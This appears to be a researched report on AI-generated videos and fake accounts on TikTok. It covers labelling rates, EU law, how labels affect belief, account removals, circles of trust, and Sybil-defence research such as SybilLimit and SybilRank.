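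Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how well these methods work together. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the 17 files to TikTok from an empty account, without declaring that they were AI-generated, and checked for labels 24 hours later. TikTok had labelled ten:

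| Tool | Machine-readable marks | Files TikTok labelled |
|---|---|---|
| CapCut, Grok, Gemini | Content Credentials | 6 of 6 |
| Meta AI, HappyHorse | Other metadata | 2 of 2 |
| Adobe | Content Credentials | 1 of 2 |
| Kling AI | Other metadata | 1 of 2 |
| OpenAI, Runway | Content Credentials | 0 of 3 |
| Luma | None | 0 of 2 |

Four of the seven files that TikTok missed came from tools that attach Content Credentials, so the standard failed here because TikTok did not act on the marks. Instagram and X both labelled the OpenAI files. TikTok labelled neither of the two Luma files, which had only a visible watermark. The test therefore provides no evidence that TikTok's detection models catch unmarked content, although two files are too few to show that they don't.

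An earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator found that TikTok labelled about a third of uploads. The two tests used different tools, so the higher rate in September may not mean that TikTok has improved.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, they found that the platforms had stripped most of the original marks, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file. This helps other platforms recognise the video as AI-generated, but only if TikTok had labelled it.

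### What European law requires

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the output. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The AI Act exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, and this exemption may cover a large share of TikTok users. It probably does not cover an operator who makes deepfakes for a living, but regulators would have to find the operator before they could enforce the Act.

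The Digital Services Act covers the spread of content. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health. The Act lists possible measures, which include marking deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to label their own posts. It does not directly oblige TikTok to label every deepfake. However, the European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend such labels, and the Act does oblige TikTok to enforce its own terms, which require creators to label realistic AI content.

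The legal definition of "deepfake" covers more than copies of real people. Under Commission guidelines from July 2026, a deepfake can show anything that exists or plausibly could, provided the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A realistic but invented news presenter would normally qualify, while a dragon would not.

### How many deepfakes carry a label

Rijsbosch and colleagues used this definition to audit TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube. At the end of August 2026, they opened new accounts and searched for 20 keywords. Fifteen, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", concerned subjects with systemic risks, and the other five concerned AI. After removing duplicates, posts from before August 2023 and some posts with several images or videos, they had 10,722 posts.

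Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, and at least two people judged each post. Among the 400 posts found through the risk keywords, they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 (33%) of which had an official AI label. Labels were much more common on posts found through the AI keywords, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are also more willing to use the label.

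The paper's abstract describes the 14 labels as "platform-applied", but the count also included labels that creators had switched on themselves. The share of deepfakes that platforms detected on their own may therefore be lower than 33%.

With only 43 deepfakes, sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 20% and 48%. The average of 11 deepfakes per platform is too few for a reliable TikTok figure. The keywords also make the sample unrepresentative of what people watch. The researchers called a post AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had judged real or unclear had an AI label, so either the researchers had failed to recognise those fakes or the labels were wrong.

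In the full set of posts, creators had applied 37% of the AI labels on TikTok, compared with about 96% of the official labels in the AI Forensics sample a year earlier. The two studies chose posts very differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that TikTok now finds considerably more AI content on its own.

### What labels do to belief

A label describes how someone made a post, but readers also treat it as evidence about whether the post is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested this with 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited through randomly chosen postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the page ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

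Readers who saw the label rated the same article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in the policy (0.10 points on a four-point scale). Their support for the policy and their general concern about misinformation did not detectably change. A label on one article therefore seems less likely to cause blanket doubt than the disinformation video that Tulin and colleagues tested.

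The label did less damage among participants who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The results imply that it lowered the article's score by about 0.08 points in that group and 0.24 among the other participants. About half of the public knew little about generative AI at the time, so the effect may have shrunk since then. The experiment covered one article on one subject, and its label named ChatGPT, so some readers may have been reacting to that product. It also provides little evidence about video.

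*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2026) separated the origin of an image from the truth of the claim beside it. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged 24 simulated social media posts. Each post paired a human-made or AI-generated image with a true or false claim, and the four combinations were equally common. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

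People correctly rejected false claims illustrated by AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9% of the time) than when it did not (82.1%). But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, which had no label. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (a *d′* of 0.41, compared with 0.47 without labels).

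People in the third group relied on the labels too, even though many were wrong. They were more likely than people in the second group to believe false claims shown with AI images, because some of those images were missing their labels. Even in the group whose labels were all correct, 67% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images and 49% thought they had seen human-made images labelled as AI. The leading wording of the questions may have inflated these figures. Three-quarters of the people who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

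A label's wording can better match its purpose. LeeYouk summarises research by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels about how content was made with labels about its potential to mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Warnings that a post could mislead were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. These warnings are harder to automate because someone has to judge the claim as well as the file.

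### What a missing label means

The finding about unlabelled images matters more on TikTok than in the experiment, because most deepfakes in the audit had no label. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies, including one from 2026 by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, that report unintended effects of labels, such as greater belief in misleading AI content that has no label. However, an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found that labelling some news headlines did not make people more likely to believe the others.

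Someone who sees labels on some videos may reasonably conclude that an unlabelled one is less likely to be synthetic. The mistake lies in how much reassurance they take from it. If *p* is the share of synthetic videos in a feed and *s* is the share of those that have a label, and no real video has one, then:

P(synthetic, given no label) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Share of videos that are synthetic | If 33% of synthetic videos have a label | If 61% do | If 90% do |
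|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 22% | 14% | 4% |
| 60% | 50% | 37% | 13% |

The first labelling rate comes from the deepfakes in the audit, and the second from its upload test across all four platforms. The third is what a trusting viewer might assume. If 30% of a feed were synthetic, this viewer would put the chance that an unlabelled video is synthetic at 4%, but at the audit's rate it would be 22%.

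Hobbyists are more likely to leave the marks in place than people who want to deceive, so labels may be least common on deceptive videos, where viewers need them most. An operator who removes the marks avoids a label and also makes the video look more authentic beside labelled ones.

### Seeing less AI content

In November 2025, TikTok announced that it would test a setting under "Manage topics" that lets people choose how much AI-generated content appears in their For You feed. Like the app's controls for dance or sport, the setting can reduce AI videos but is not meant to remove them entirely.

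The setting can only act on videos that TikTok recognises as AI-generated. The table above therefore also shows the best result the setting could achieve, if it replaced every labelled video with an unlabelled one. At a labelling rate of 33%, a feed that was 30% synthetic would still be 22% synthetic. Viewers who ask for less AI might also trust the remaining videos more.

On 20 November 2026, TikTok launched a tool worldwide that helps public figures find deepfakes of themselves and report them to its safety teams (CP24, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026). A second tool lets any user check content, but it covers only material made in apps owned by TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance (Chen, *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections*, 2026). It therefore does not help viewers check a video made with another company's generator.

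### Removing accounts

In July 2026, TikTok announced a test of AI spam detection that targets whole accounts, not single videos. The test builds on the company's existing automated moderation, according to ITWeb's *TikTok tests AI-generated spam detection in SA* (2026).

Judging an account can be much more accurate than judging one video. Suppose a detector flags half of all synthetic videos and a tenth of real ones. If TikTok checked one video from each account and removed the account if that video was flagged, it would miss half of the fully synthetic accounts and remove a tenth of the human ones. If it checked 20 videos from each account and removed the account only if at least six were flagged, it would catch about 98% of fully synthetic accounts and wrongly remove about 1% of human ones. These last figures assume that the detector's errors are independent from one video to the next,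 but a human creator with an unusual filter or voice might trigger the detector every time.

TikTok removed 77 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2025 (HapaKenya, *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement*, 2025). The count rose to 119 million in the third quarter (Lanka Business Online, *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*) and 148 million in the fourth (Arab News, *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*, 2026), then fell to 86 million in the first quarter of 2026. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, puts removals of fake likes and spam in the billions but gives no exact count.

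The fall of more than 40% between the last two quarters could mean that operators created fewer fake accounts, that TikTok caught fewer of them or that it blocked more before they could register. The count alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Even a steady number of removals reveals little about how many fake accounts remain. Suppose operators create 100 million every quarter. If TikTok removes 90% of all the fakes on the platform each quarter, the number left at the end of the quarter settles at about 11 million. If it removes only 10%, the number left settles at about 900 million. In both cases, TikTok ends up removing 100 million a quarter, because removals then equal the number of new fakes.

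The best outside evidence on the removal rate comes from the NATO centre's purchases, in which TikTok removed 4% of the fake accounts within five weeks. At that pace it would remove about 10% in a quarter. But those accounts had already survived long enough for someone to sell their services, so they were probably harder to catch than most. TikTok may remove most fake accounts soon after they register and very few of the rest.

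The number of accounts also does not show how many people they reached. SecurityLab cites a TikTok report on a covert network from Kazakhstan in which six accounts had almost 493,000 followers. Removing those six could matter more than removing millions of spam accounts with no followers. SecurityLab also points out that TikTok counts fake accounts, not bots, and that people run some of them by hand.

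Faster removal also hurts honest users when TikTok takes down their videos by mistake. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175 million videos for all kinds of violations and later reinstated 8.4 million, or nearly 5%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The number of mistaken removals may be higher, because some creators may never have appealed.

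TikTok could show how many fake accounts remain by investigating a random sample of active accounts each quarter and publishing the share it finds to be fake. It could also publish how many views and followers fake accounts had gained before it removed them. Outsiders can repeat the NATO centre's test and track how long purchased accounts survive, but they see only the accounts that sellers choose to supply.

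## Circles of trust: how they work and where they fail

TikTok labels only some synthetic videos and removes only some fake accounts, so a viewer who needs to know whether a person is real may do better relying on people they already know. A circle of trust is a set of people who accept each other's accounts and content because they know or can vouch for one another. A family group chat or a club that meets once a month can be one. Members rely on what Schneier calls interpersonal trust.

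### What a circle can check

Someone who gets an odd message from a cousin can test it in ways that aren't possible with a video on the For You feed. They can ask about something they did together, preferably something neither ever typed into the app, because an account thief can read old messages. They can also phone the cousin on a number they already have. An impostor would then need to control both the account and the phone line, which is much harder unless the cousin has lost the phone.

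They can also wait until they next see the cousin. Appleton (2023), a designer who gave talks on generative AI and the web, expects people to value meeting in person more as they come to doubt everyone online. Two people who have met can each confirm the other is human.

A relationship also gives people something to lose. If a cousin keeps sharing false stories, her relatives will confront her and may stop believing her. Viewers of a synthetic news presenter have none of these checks. They share no past with the presenter, have no other way to contact it and will never meet it, and its operator can start again under a new name.

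### A real friend can send a fake video

A friend who is known to be a real person can still forward fake content. For example, an aunt might see the TikTok video in which a copy of the surgeon Brad Weening claims that turmeric lowers blood sugar, and send it to the family's group chat. Her relatives know she is real and means well, so they may believe the video even though nobody has checked whether it really shows the surgeon.

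The aunt does filter out some fakes. Suppose 30% of the health videos she sees are synthetic and she forwards only those that look real to her. If she judges them as well as the viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues, 21% of what she forwards will be synthetic. If her nephew then judged each video himself, with the same skill but errors independent of hers, and forwarded only those that looked real to him, the share would fall to 14%. If he and any relatives after him forward everything they receive, the share stays at 21%.

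Brodzinski's *Trust Networks as Antidote to AI Slop* describes a screenshot that circulated during an outage of Amazon's cloud service. It showed a news article with a headline about how much of Amazon's code AI was writing. The screenshot passed through at least two colleagues before it reached Brodzinski, who looked up the article and found that it had a different headline and was about something else. The colleagues were real people acting in good faith, but it had not occurred to them to check a screenshot.

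Private forwarding can also help a video reach strangers. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the app ranks videos partly by whether people will send them to a friend, according to om.co's *Who decides what's real in the age of AI?* A family that passes around a fake on Instagram may therefore help whoever posted it reach a larger public audience.

A circle has an advantage in correcting mistakes. If someone shares a video in a family chat claiming that turmeric can replace diabetes medication, and a niece who works as a nurse replies that it can't, the people who saw the video there can see her answer and know why they should believe her. Someone who saw the same video on their For You feed may never see a correction.

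### Whether people are moving to private groups

The most detailed platform data come from an antitrust case in which the US Federal Trade Commission failed to show that Meta had a monopoly. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Facebook and Instagram users have become far less likely to post publicly and now share mainly through private messages. In January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Over the previous two years, that share had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram.

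In the same period, the share of time people spent on Reels, short videos mostly from strangers, more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. People therefore still watch strangers in public feeds, but they now talk to friends in private rather than in the same feed. TikTok users spend more than 70% of their time in the app on the For You feed.

Meta had a reason to stress the decline of friends' posts, because it wanted to show that it competes with TikTok. Many of the documents the court cites are internal planning papers, which are usually more candid than testimony. But many of them date from after the Commission sued in 2020, when Meta's staff knew a court might read them.

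News surveys suggest that private messaging is growing alongside public video, not replacing it. NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) lists WhatsApp with YouTube, TikTok and Instagram among the platforms whose use for news has grown steadily. Facebook Messenger, which is also private, has grown little as a news source over the past decade. In India, 58% of respondents get news from YouTube and 56% through WhatsApp, according to Newslaundry's *58% news from YouTube, 56% via WhatsApp* (2026). The Indian respondents are younger English speakers, and the WhatsApp figure may include people who follow a publisher's channel instead of talking with friends.

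There is less evidence about TikTok. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, about eight in ten TikTok users gave entertainment as a major reason for using the app, while Snapchat users were more likely to go there for friends and family. TikTok has also tried to attract private conversation. It introduced group chats for up to 32 people in 2024 (MacRumors, *TikTok Rolls Out Group Chats With Up to 32 Users*, 2024) and later added voice messages of up to a minute (Mason, *TikTok brings audio messaging to DMs*). We can't tell from these launches how many people use the features.

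Most adults on TikTok also have little public posting to give up, because they already mainly watch. Pew Research Center found that, among American adults who use TikTok, the most active 25% make 98% of the publicly accessible videos.

### Bots and the older reasons

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gives six causes for the change at Facebook and Instagram, and neither bots nor AI-generated content is among them. Smartphone ownership in the United States rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, which made group chats convenient. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. The software that recommends videos, the only artificial intelligence on the list, improved. Friend lists filled up with people users no longer cared about, and TikTok's success pushed Meta to copy it. Finally, social norms turned against posting to hundreds of people at once.

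The best-known essay on the retreat, Strickler's *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet* (2019), attributes it to other people's behaviour. It argues that people were moving to newsletters, private accounts and group chats to escape ads, tracking, trolling and hype. The title comes from the novelist Liu Cixin's image of a forest that seems empty at night because the animals are hiding from predators. In private spaces, Strickler wrote, people can be themselves "because we know who else is there". In *The blessing and the thirst*, Strickler later added the pandemic and the hostile politics of 2020 as causes. Rao, in *The Extended Internet Universe*, calls these private spaces the "cozyweb".

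Harassment can come from real people. Appleton gives the example of a woman who posted on Twitter about her happy mornings drinking coffee in the garden with her husband and received many resentful replies. Appleton also listed automated marketing and bots among the things that drive people away, and predicted in 2023 that generative AI would make the public web even less inviting.

The timing is also evidence against bots as the original cause of the retreat from public posting. Instagram planning documents from 2021 already discussed people's declining interest in posting publicly, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Dead Forest Theory*, an essay written with AI assistance, Rao argues that language models arrived only after the retreat was well under way.

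These essays are weak evidence about the general public. Appleton admits to being "very online", and people who write on the web for a living or for pleasure have much more public activity to withdraw than someone who watches TikTok and messages relatives. The central image is also ambiguous. wrecka.ge's *Against the Dark Forest* points out that Strickler first uses the dark forest to mean the dangerous internet and then, one sentence later, the refuge from it.

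Bots may have sped up the move since 2023, but the available figures are not enough to separate their effect from that of the older causes. Researchers could do so by asking the same people every few months where they post, whom they talk to and why they changed, and by checking the answers against their activity on the platforms.

### Chains of vouching

A person can know only so many people well, so circles of trust grow when members vouch for others. Brodzinski trusted Jose, Jose trusted Martin, and Martin trusted James, so Brodzinski came to trust James too. If each of these three judgements has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three are right 86% of the time (0.95³). With six judgements the chance falls to 74%, and with 14 it falls below half.

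A second chain to the same person makes vouching more reliable. If two chains of three links lead to James and share no link, there is a 98% chance that at least one contains no mistake. If both chains end with Martin vouching for James, the chance falls to 94%, because a mistake by Martin spoils both.

The 95% also depends on what share of the accounts trying to get in are fake. Suppose someone accepts every real person who approaches her and is fooled by one fake in ten. If one approach in 20 comes from a fake, 99.5% of the people she accepts are real. If half do, only 91% are, and a chain of three people like her is sound only 75% of the time. So as cheap synthetic accounts multiply, people's vouching becomes less reliable even if their judgement stays the same.

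People can use a chain of trust to answer only the question that each person in it considered. Jose may know that Martin exists and is good at his job without knowing whether Martin checks the news stories he shares.

Brodzinski expects good links to attract further connections and bad ones to fade. This works when people discover failures, such as a recommended job candidate who turns out to be hopeless. It works less well for synthetic accounts, because someone who vouches for a convincing fake may never find out.

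### Using friendships to limit fake accounts

Computer scientists have built defences on a similar idea. In a Sybil attack, someone gains influence in a system by creating many false identities. The attacker can easily create a million accounts and link them to one another, but a link to a real person needs that person's consent. Researchers call these links to real people attack edges, and their defences use the number of attack edges to limit how many fakes the system accepts, however many the attacker creates.

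*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, does this with random paths through a network of friendships. To be accepted, an account registers itself along such paths, and a real user accepts it if one of their own paths meets one of the account's. Paths that begin among the fakes can reach real users only across an attack edge. Paths that cross the same edge merge, which leaves the fakes with only a small number of places to register.

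Longer paths have more of these places. An earlier system, SybilGuard, sent one long path from each account, while SybilLimit sends many short ones. In a network of *n* real users, the change reduces the number of fakes that get through to the order of log *n* for each attack edge.

With a million users and 100 attack edges, the limit is about 2,000 fakes, which is 100 times the base-2 logarithm of a million (about 20), up to a constant factor that the formula does not specify. When Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on an artificial network of a million users, about 10 fakes got through per attack edge, which would be about 1,000 for 100 edges. The table applies these rates to larger attacks.

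| Attack edges | Edges × log₂ *n* | SybilLimit at its tested rate | SybilGuard at its tested rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 20,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | No limit |

At about 100,000 attack edges, the fakes that SybilLimit accepts would equal the real users in number, and its guarantee runs out.

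*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, presents SybilRank, a system for companies that can see the whole network. SybilRank ranks accounts instead of accepting or rejecting them. It first gives points to some accounts that staff have confirmed as real. At each step, every account divides its points equally among its friends. The process stops after about log *n* steps, before many points have crossed the attack edges. The system then divides each account's points by its number of friends and ranks accounts by the result, which should put fakes near the bottom.

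In an example with five real accounts and four fakes, the real accounts hold 85% of the points after four steps. If the process ran for more than 50 steps, the points would spread in proportion to each account's number of friends, and the ranking would no longer separate real accounts from fakes. If attack edges fall at random, the number of fakes that rank above real users is again on the order of log *n* per edge.

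Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Almost all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users had reported were fake. Staff still had to inspect accounts before suspending them, because a real person with few connections to the rest of the network can also rank low.

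### The assumptions, and how AI strains them

Both defences assume that real users are so well connected that a random path's position soon stops depending on where it began. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in data from two social networks and a database of research publications. Cao and colleagues cite later measurements showing that some networks need more steps.

Each link must also reflect a relationship that both people accept. A TikTok follow does not, because it goes one way and people follow strangers freely. TikTok could instead use mutual follows or the phone contacts it encourages users to import. Even then, the defence would limit only fake friends, and the For You feed could still show a synthetic presenter's videos to people who have never befriended the account.

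The weakest assumption is that fake accounts befriend few real users, and it was in doubt before generative AI. *Social Turing Tests*, a study of fake accounts on Facebook and the Chinese network Renren, proposed having people inspect profiles for signs of a fake because attackers were already befriending real users with realistic accounts. *Íntegro* (2017), a paper on a later defence, warns that attackers can befriend many real users with simple social tricks. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook's automated defences caught only 20% of the fakes that researchers had planted.

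Persuasive AI accounts reduce the labour of creating attack edges. If one person in ten accepts a friendly stranger, an operator who wanted 100,000 attack edges would have to approach a million people. This would take one person 137 years at 20 approaches a day, while software that held 10,000 conversations a day would need 100 days. A platform can limit how many requests each account sends, but the operator can use more accounts.

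Newer defences look at how people respond to friend requests. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a system tested at Facebook that examines whom a new account tries to befriend and who accepts. It scored above 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, for accounts that had sent only a few requests. However, it relies on people responding differently to fake accounts than to real ones, and a persuasive fake makes that difference smaller.

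The system in *Íntegro* predicts which real users are likely to befriend fake accounts, then gives their friendships less weight. At Tuenti, it ranked users much better than SybilRank did. If AI accounts become able to fool almost anyone, the prediction will help less, because easy victims will no longer be a small group that the system can pick out.

### How a circle fails

A stolen account is dangerous because its friends still see genuine photographs, old conversations and mutual friends. Yu and colleagues count a hijacked account as a fake, so each of its friendships with real users becomes an attack edge. Stealing an account with 100 friends would give the thief 100 such edges, enough for about 1,000 more fakes at SybilLimit's tested rate.

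Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues usually mistook a cloned voice for the original speaker, so recognizing a friend's voice is not reliable proof of identity, though many people would consider it conclusive. A thief who has taken over a TikTok account could clone the owner's voice from any videos posted there and send voice messages to the owner's friends. Friends can protect themselves by calling back on a number they already have, or by agreeing on a password in person.

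Calling back does not help against a patient infiltrator, because the infiltrator will answer. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) notes that fake accounts can behave well at first and attack later, and that the damage can far exceed what they contributed. People have always been able to infiltrate groups this way, but it took months of attention for each victim. An AI agent can remember birthdays and send encouraging replies in hundreds of groups at once.

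An infiltrator needs to fool only one member of a group. If each of 30 members has an independent 5% chance of being fooled into inviting a fake account, the chance that at least one will do so is 79%. TikTok lets users aged 16 and 17 join a group chat only if at least one mutual friend is in it. This keeps out complete strangers, but not someone who has already deceived one friend.

Trust can also make honest mistakes travel further. In a hypothetical example, everyone who forwards a false video reaches 20 people. If 2% of recipients forward it, each forward leads to an average of 0.4 more, and the video soon dies out. If people are less careful with something from a friend and 10% forward it, each forward leads to two more, and after five rounds people have sent it 63 times. A modest loss of caution can therefore determine whether a falsehood dies out or keeps spreading.

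### What withdrawal costs

People who rely only on their circle hear less from outsiders, who often know things that friends do not. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). If one person is close to two others, those two will probably know each other. A link between otherwise separate groups is therefore usually a weak one between acquaintances. Thirty close friends who all know one another tend to hear the same news, while thirty acquaintances who each belong to a different group of 30 can pass on news from 900 people.

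Granovetter studied people in a Boston suburb who had recently found a job through a contact. He asked them how often they had seen that contact at the time. Of 54 people, 17% had seen the contact at least twice a week, 56% less often but more than once a year, and 28% once a year or less. The sample was small and consisted of professionals and managers, but the results fit the argument that acquaintances bring in information that close friends lack.

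Granovetter's argument applies better to the old Facebook feed than to TikTok. A stranger on a For You feed will probably never mention a job to the viewer, as an acquaintance might. The court described Facebook posts from a casual college friend or someone the user once met at a party as increasingly dull, but these are the weak ties that Granovetter valued. Recommended videos and group chats had begun to displace those posts before AI slop became common. Someone who now gives up the For You feed also loses the strangers, except those whose videos friends forward.

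Newcomers fare worse because they have nobody to vouch for them. A reader of Brodzinski's article who had just started a blog asked how he could ever gain the author's trust, since they would probably never meet. Appleton points out that a preference for meeting in person disadvantages disabled people, carers, parents of young children and people who cannot afford to live in cities. Software defences have a similar bias, since SybilRank can give low scores to real users who have few links to the accounts it starts from.

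Private groups also keep what they learn to themselves. Appleton complains that outsiders cannot search the knowledge people store in apps such as Discord. Strickler regretted not telling distant friends and relatives about family milestones, and worried that people who leave the large platforms give up their influence there while most of the audience stays. Rao argues that each group develops a history and vocabulary that outsiders cannot follow, until strangers no longer share a reality.

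Rao's conclusion is too strong, given how much time people still spend watching strangers' videos. But the For You feed does not provide much common ground either, because it adapts to each viewer's interests. Two people who leave TikTok for separate group chats may not have been watching the same videos there.

### Trust beyond acquaintances

Institutions offer an alternative to relying only on friends or accepting an unfiltered feed. Schneier gives the example of restaurant customers, who eat food made by strangers because health rules govern the kitchen. Getting a loan used to require a personal relationship with a banker. Now an algorithm decides, and people have more lenders to choose from. One of Schneier's readers objected that people rejected by the algorithm no longer have anyone to appeal to. Institutions can therefore admit people who have no connections, but they need a way to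 correct their mistakes.

A newspaper can serve this role for news. Its readers do not know the reporters, but they know where to complain and can see whether the paper corrects its errors. The AI quiz at the Süddeutsche Zeitung suggests that people who fear fakes may turn to an institution as well as to a group chat, at least if they already trust a newspaper.

Open communities can give newcomers a way in. Brodzinski told the new blogger to join groups that shared his interests, as people did before social media, and to take part and be helpful until others recognised him. A community could also let members sponsor newcomers, limit how many each member may sponsor, and give new accounts few powers at first. It doesn't have to exclude every fake account. Yu and colleagues point out that many shared tasks, such as voting on what is spam, still work if there are few enough fakes relative to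 honest users.

On TikTok, the most practical way to extend a circle of trust may be to include creators whom viewers have followed for years. NewscastStudio reports that 27% of people worldwide get some news from creators who focus on news. A creator with a long record has a reputation to protect, and regular viewers, who know the creator's face, voice and opinions, may notice when a video is out of character. But the creator does not know these viewers and will not answer a call from one of them to confirm that a video is real.

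Operators can also copy a familiar face, as they did with the doctors from *Talking With Docs*. The viewer therefore has to check that a video comes from the creator's own account, not just that it shows the right person. This check is quick and catches most simple copies, but it fails if someone has stolen the account or the creator has sold it.
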